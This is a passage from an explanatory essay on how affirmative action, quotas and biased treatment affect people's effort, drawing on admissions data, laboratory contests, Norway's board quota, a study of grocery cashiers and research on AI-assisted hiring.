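The two findings call for some caution because they come from different data and measure different things. Attendance is the closest measure of effort. Grades and test scores also reflect teaching, and a pupil can enter the competition by applying to college without having studied any harder.

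White pupils improved even though the policy left them with fewer places, possibly because they had to compete harder with one another. In the contest model of Emelianov and colleagues, the advantaged group sometimes works harder under a quota for this reason, and the same could happen under a looser preference for minority applicants. Among minority pupils, the improvements came mainly from the top half of the test-score distribution. Akhtari and colleagues say the policy most increased the return to studying for these pupils, and a preference at a selective university does little for pupils with no prospect of applying to one.

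In Rio de Janeiro, by contrast, the economists Bruno Ferman and Juliano Assunção found evidence that black secondary pupils' test scores fell after elite universities adopted a quota. Khanna cites their work as an example of complacency, in which the strongest members of a group study less because they expect to get in anyway.

In *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022) ran a field experiment that paid students according to how well they did on a mathematics exam relative to others. They tracked how much the students practised on a mathematics website beforehand, and compared a contest that ignored students' group with an affirmative action contest that favoured disadvantaged students. Most disadvantaged students studied more and did better on the exam under affirmative action, but the most able of them did worse. On average, both study and exam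 performance rose.

An invented example shows why the strongest students might ease off. Suppose a student's prize rises evenly from 0 to 1 with their rank, and a unit of study costs between 1 and 2, depending on the student. Groups A and B are the same size. In A, three times as many students find study easy (a cost of 1) as find it very hard (a cost of 2), and in B the ratio is reversed. The table shows how much each student chooses to study.

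| | One contest for everyone | Separate contests, student in B | Separate contests, student in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Cost of 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Cost of 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Average in the group | 0.25 in B, 0.36 in A | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Extra study helps a student pass rivals, so it helps more when many rivals are close by. Under the quota, the best students in B compete only with others in B, where they have few close rivals, so they can study a little less. In this example, only about 5% of B do so.

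The experiment and the Texas records seem to conflict on strong pupils, possibly because they cover different groups. The top half of all pupils includes many who are near the standard of a selective university but not sure of a place, and they have the most to gain from another hour of study. The very best pupils may work less without lowering the average for the top half.

The experiment has an advantage over the other studies because it recorded practice as well as results. But its prizes were small compared with a university place, and students had only one exam to prepare for. It shows how people respond immediately to a contest they understand, but provides little evidence about whether a family will plan ten years of schooling around a quota.

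The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions makes it possible to test the reverse change. If the Texas pattern holds, minority pupils in the top half should attend less and earn lower grades than they would have under the old rules. Nobody appears to have published a study of pupils' preparation since the ruling. The first pupils to spend all four years of high school under the ban started in the autumn of 2023 and are only now applying to university.

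### Entering a contest and working hard in it

Much of the research on women is about whether they enter a competition, which is easy to confuse with how hard they work. Suppose 100 women apply for a programme and have trained for an average of 10 hours a month. After a rule change, another 50 apply who have trained for an average of 4 hours a month. The average among applicants falls from 10 hours to 8, although nobody trains less and the newcomers may train more than they used to. Data on applicants alone could make it seem that effort fell. They could also make it seem that effort rose if a new rule deterred the least prepared women from applying.

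In a laboratory experiment reported in *How Costly Is Diversity?* (2013), Muriel Niederle, Carmit Segal and Lise Vesterlund had groups of three men and three women solve addition problems for money. Participants could choose a fixed payment for each correct answer or a tournament that paid more per answer, but only to the two winners. Many women who could have won chose the fixed payment. When the same participants chose under a rule that guaranteed at least one winner would be a woman, more women and fewer men entered the tournament.

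The change was larger than the new chances of winning could explain. The guarantee made the contest partly one among women, and the researchers think women were more willing to compete against other women. If so, the payoff formula should also include how a person feels about the contest itself, and two rules that give women the same chance of winning could lead different numbers of them to compete.

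In *Affirmative Action Policies Promote Women and Do Not Harm Efficiency in the Laboratory* (2012), Loukas Balafoutas and Matthias Sutter tested a quota, two sizes of bonus added to women's scores, and a rerun of the competition if no woman won. Women entered the competition more often under each policy, and performance was at least as good as without any policy, both during the competition and afterwards. In Schotter and Weigelt's contest, by contrast, bonuses lowered effort.

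But participants already knew how to add and had only a few minutes, so they could vary their concentration but not acquire a skill. The experiments are good evidence that a quota brings capable women into a contest without making anyone give up immediately. They don't show whether a quota leads women to invest more over several years, and the best evidence on that question is less encouraging.

In late 2003 Norway passed a law requiring at least 40% of each sex on the boards of public limited companies. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2019) studied its effects in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*. The women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than their predecessors, which suggests that companies had been overlooking good candidates. But the share of women who enrolled in business degrees did not change. Young women with graduate business degrees did better early in their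 careers after the reform, but so did those with graduate science degrees, so the quota may not be the reason. Seven years after the quota took full effect, the researchers found very little benefit for women in business beyond those who had joined boards.

Differences in reward plausibly explain the contrast with India. A pupil in an OBC family could qualify for most kinds of government job by finishing secondary school. A student in Oslo who chose a business degree because of the board quota would have to wait perhaps twenty years for a position that very few people ever reach, so the quota added almost nothing to what she could expect to gain at 19. Quotas at the top of a profession may well be fair to women who are already qualified, but they are a weak way to encourage others to train.

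### Cashiers and biased managers

People's effort can also change from one day to the next while their skills stay the same. Glover, Pallais and Pariente measured this in a French grocery chain (*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, 2016). They followed new cashiers on six-month trial contracts in 34 stores, according to *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

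Cashiers worked under different managers on different days, in pairings that were almost random. The researchers measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly a person links a group with good or bad words. When minority cashiers worked under a biased manager, they were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and left longer gaps between customers. Majority cashiers did not respond this way.

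The same cashiers did better on other days, so lack of ability can't explain the difference. Glover and colleagues think the biased managers had less contact with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. This differs a little from Coate and Loury's account, in which workers don't train because they expect employers to ignore their training. In the stores, giving cashiers less attention was apparently enough to reduce their effort, even if managers never expressed a low opinion of them.

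Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average, but minority cashiers did significantly better than majority cashiers on days with unbiased managers. Suppose that a majority cashier always scans 19 items a minute, and a minority cashier scans 20 under an unbiased manager and 18 under a biased one. If half the managers are biased, both average 19. An employer comparing the averages would see two equally good workers and no sign of discrimination, even though the minority cashier is the better worker.

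An employer could also build the bias into an algorithm by using such records to measure effort. If three quarters of the managers were biased, the minority cashier would average 18.5 items a minute, and a model trained on scanning speeds would rate them below the majority cashier. Parity given effort would not correct this, because the cashier's effort really was lower, and the rule would treat them like anyone else who scans at that speed, regardless of why they had slowed down.

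The study of the stores provides the clearest evidence that unequal treatment lowers the effort of the people who suffer it, but it doesn't show whether the effect accumulates. A cashier who works under a biased manager twice a week may recover the next day, as the data suggest, or may eventually leave the job. The study also concerns how individual managers behave, which is harder for an employer to change than a published rule or a threshold.

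### When an algorithm applies the rule

The research on algorithms is mostly about entry. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci (2023) report two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. In one, telling applicants that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates. In the other, evaluators tended to rate women lower than men, but the gap closed when they could see the AI's scores.

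The first result shows that the kind of assessor can affect who competes. Women may have expected a machine to be less biased than a person. If so, the effect would depend on the machine's reputation and could disappear after a scandal. Finishing an application takes much less effort than learning to program, and the experiments did not follow people long enough, or collect the right data, to show whether women who expect an AI assessor invest more in their skills.

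No published study appears to have measured how much effort men and women, or people of different races, made before and after a lender, employer or university added a fairness constraint to a classifier it was using. The studies of AI assessment described earlier changed who did the assessing, and the studies of credit-score emails changed what people knew about their own position. Neither changed how fairly a rule treated different groups.

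One practical reason is that companies seldom announce model changes, and applicants can't respond to a change they haven't heard about. Another is that even when applicants do hear of a change, the lender has no record of their effort.

The Indian studies suggest a way to test how people respond to the constrained rule. A lender could introduce the rule in some branches a few years before others and tell customers in those branches what now counts. Researchers would then compare how many people apply, how many hours they work or train, and how many later repay in each set of branches, separately for men and women of each race. They would also have to survey people who never apply, since the new rule may have discouraged them. A few months would be enough to see a change in applications. Changes in training and repayment would take years, and a lender that retrained its model in the meantime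 would change the rule people were responding to.
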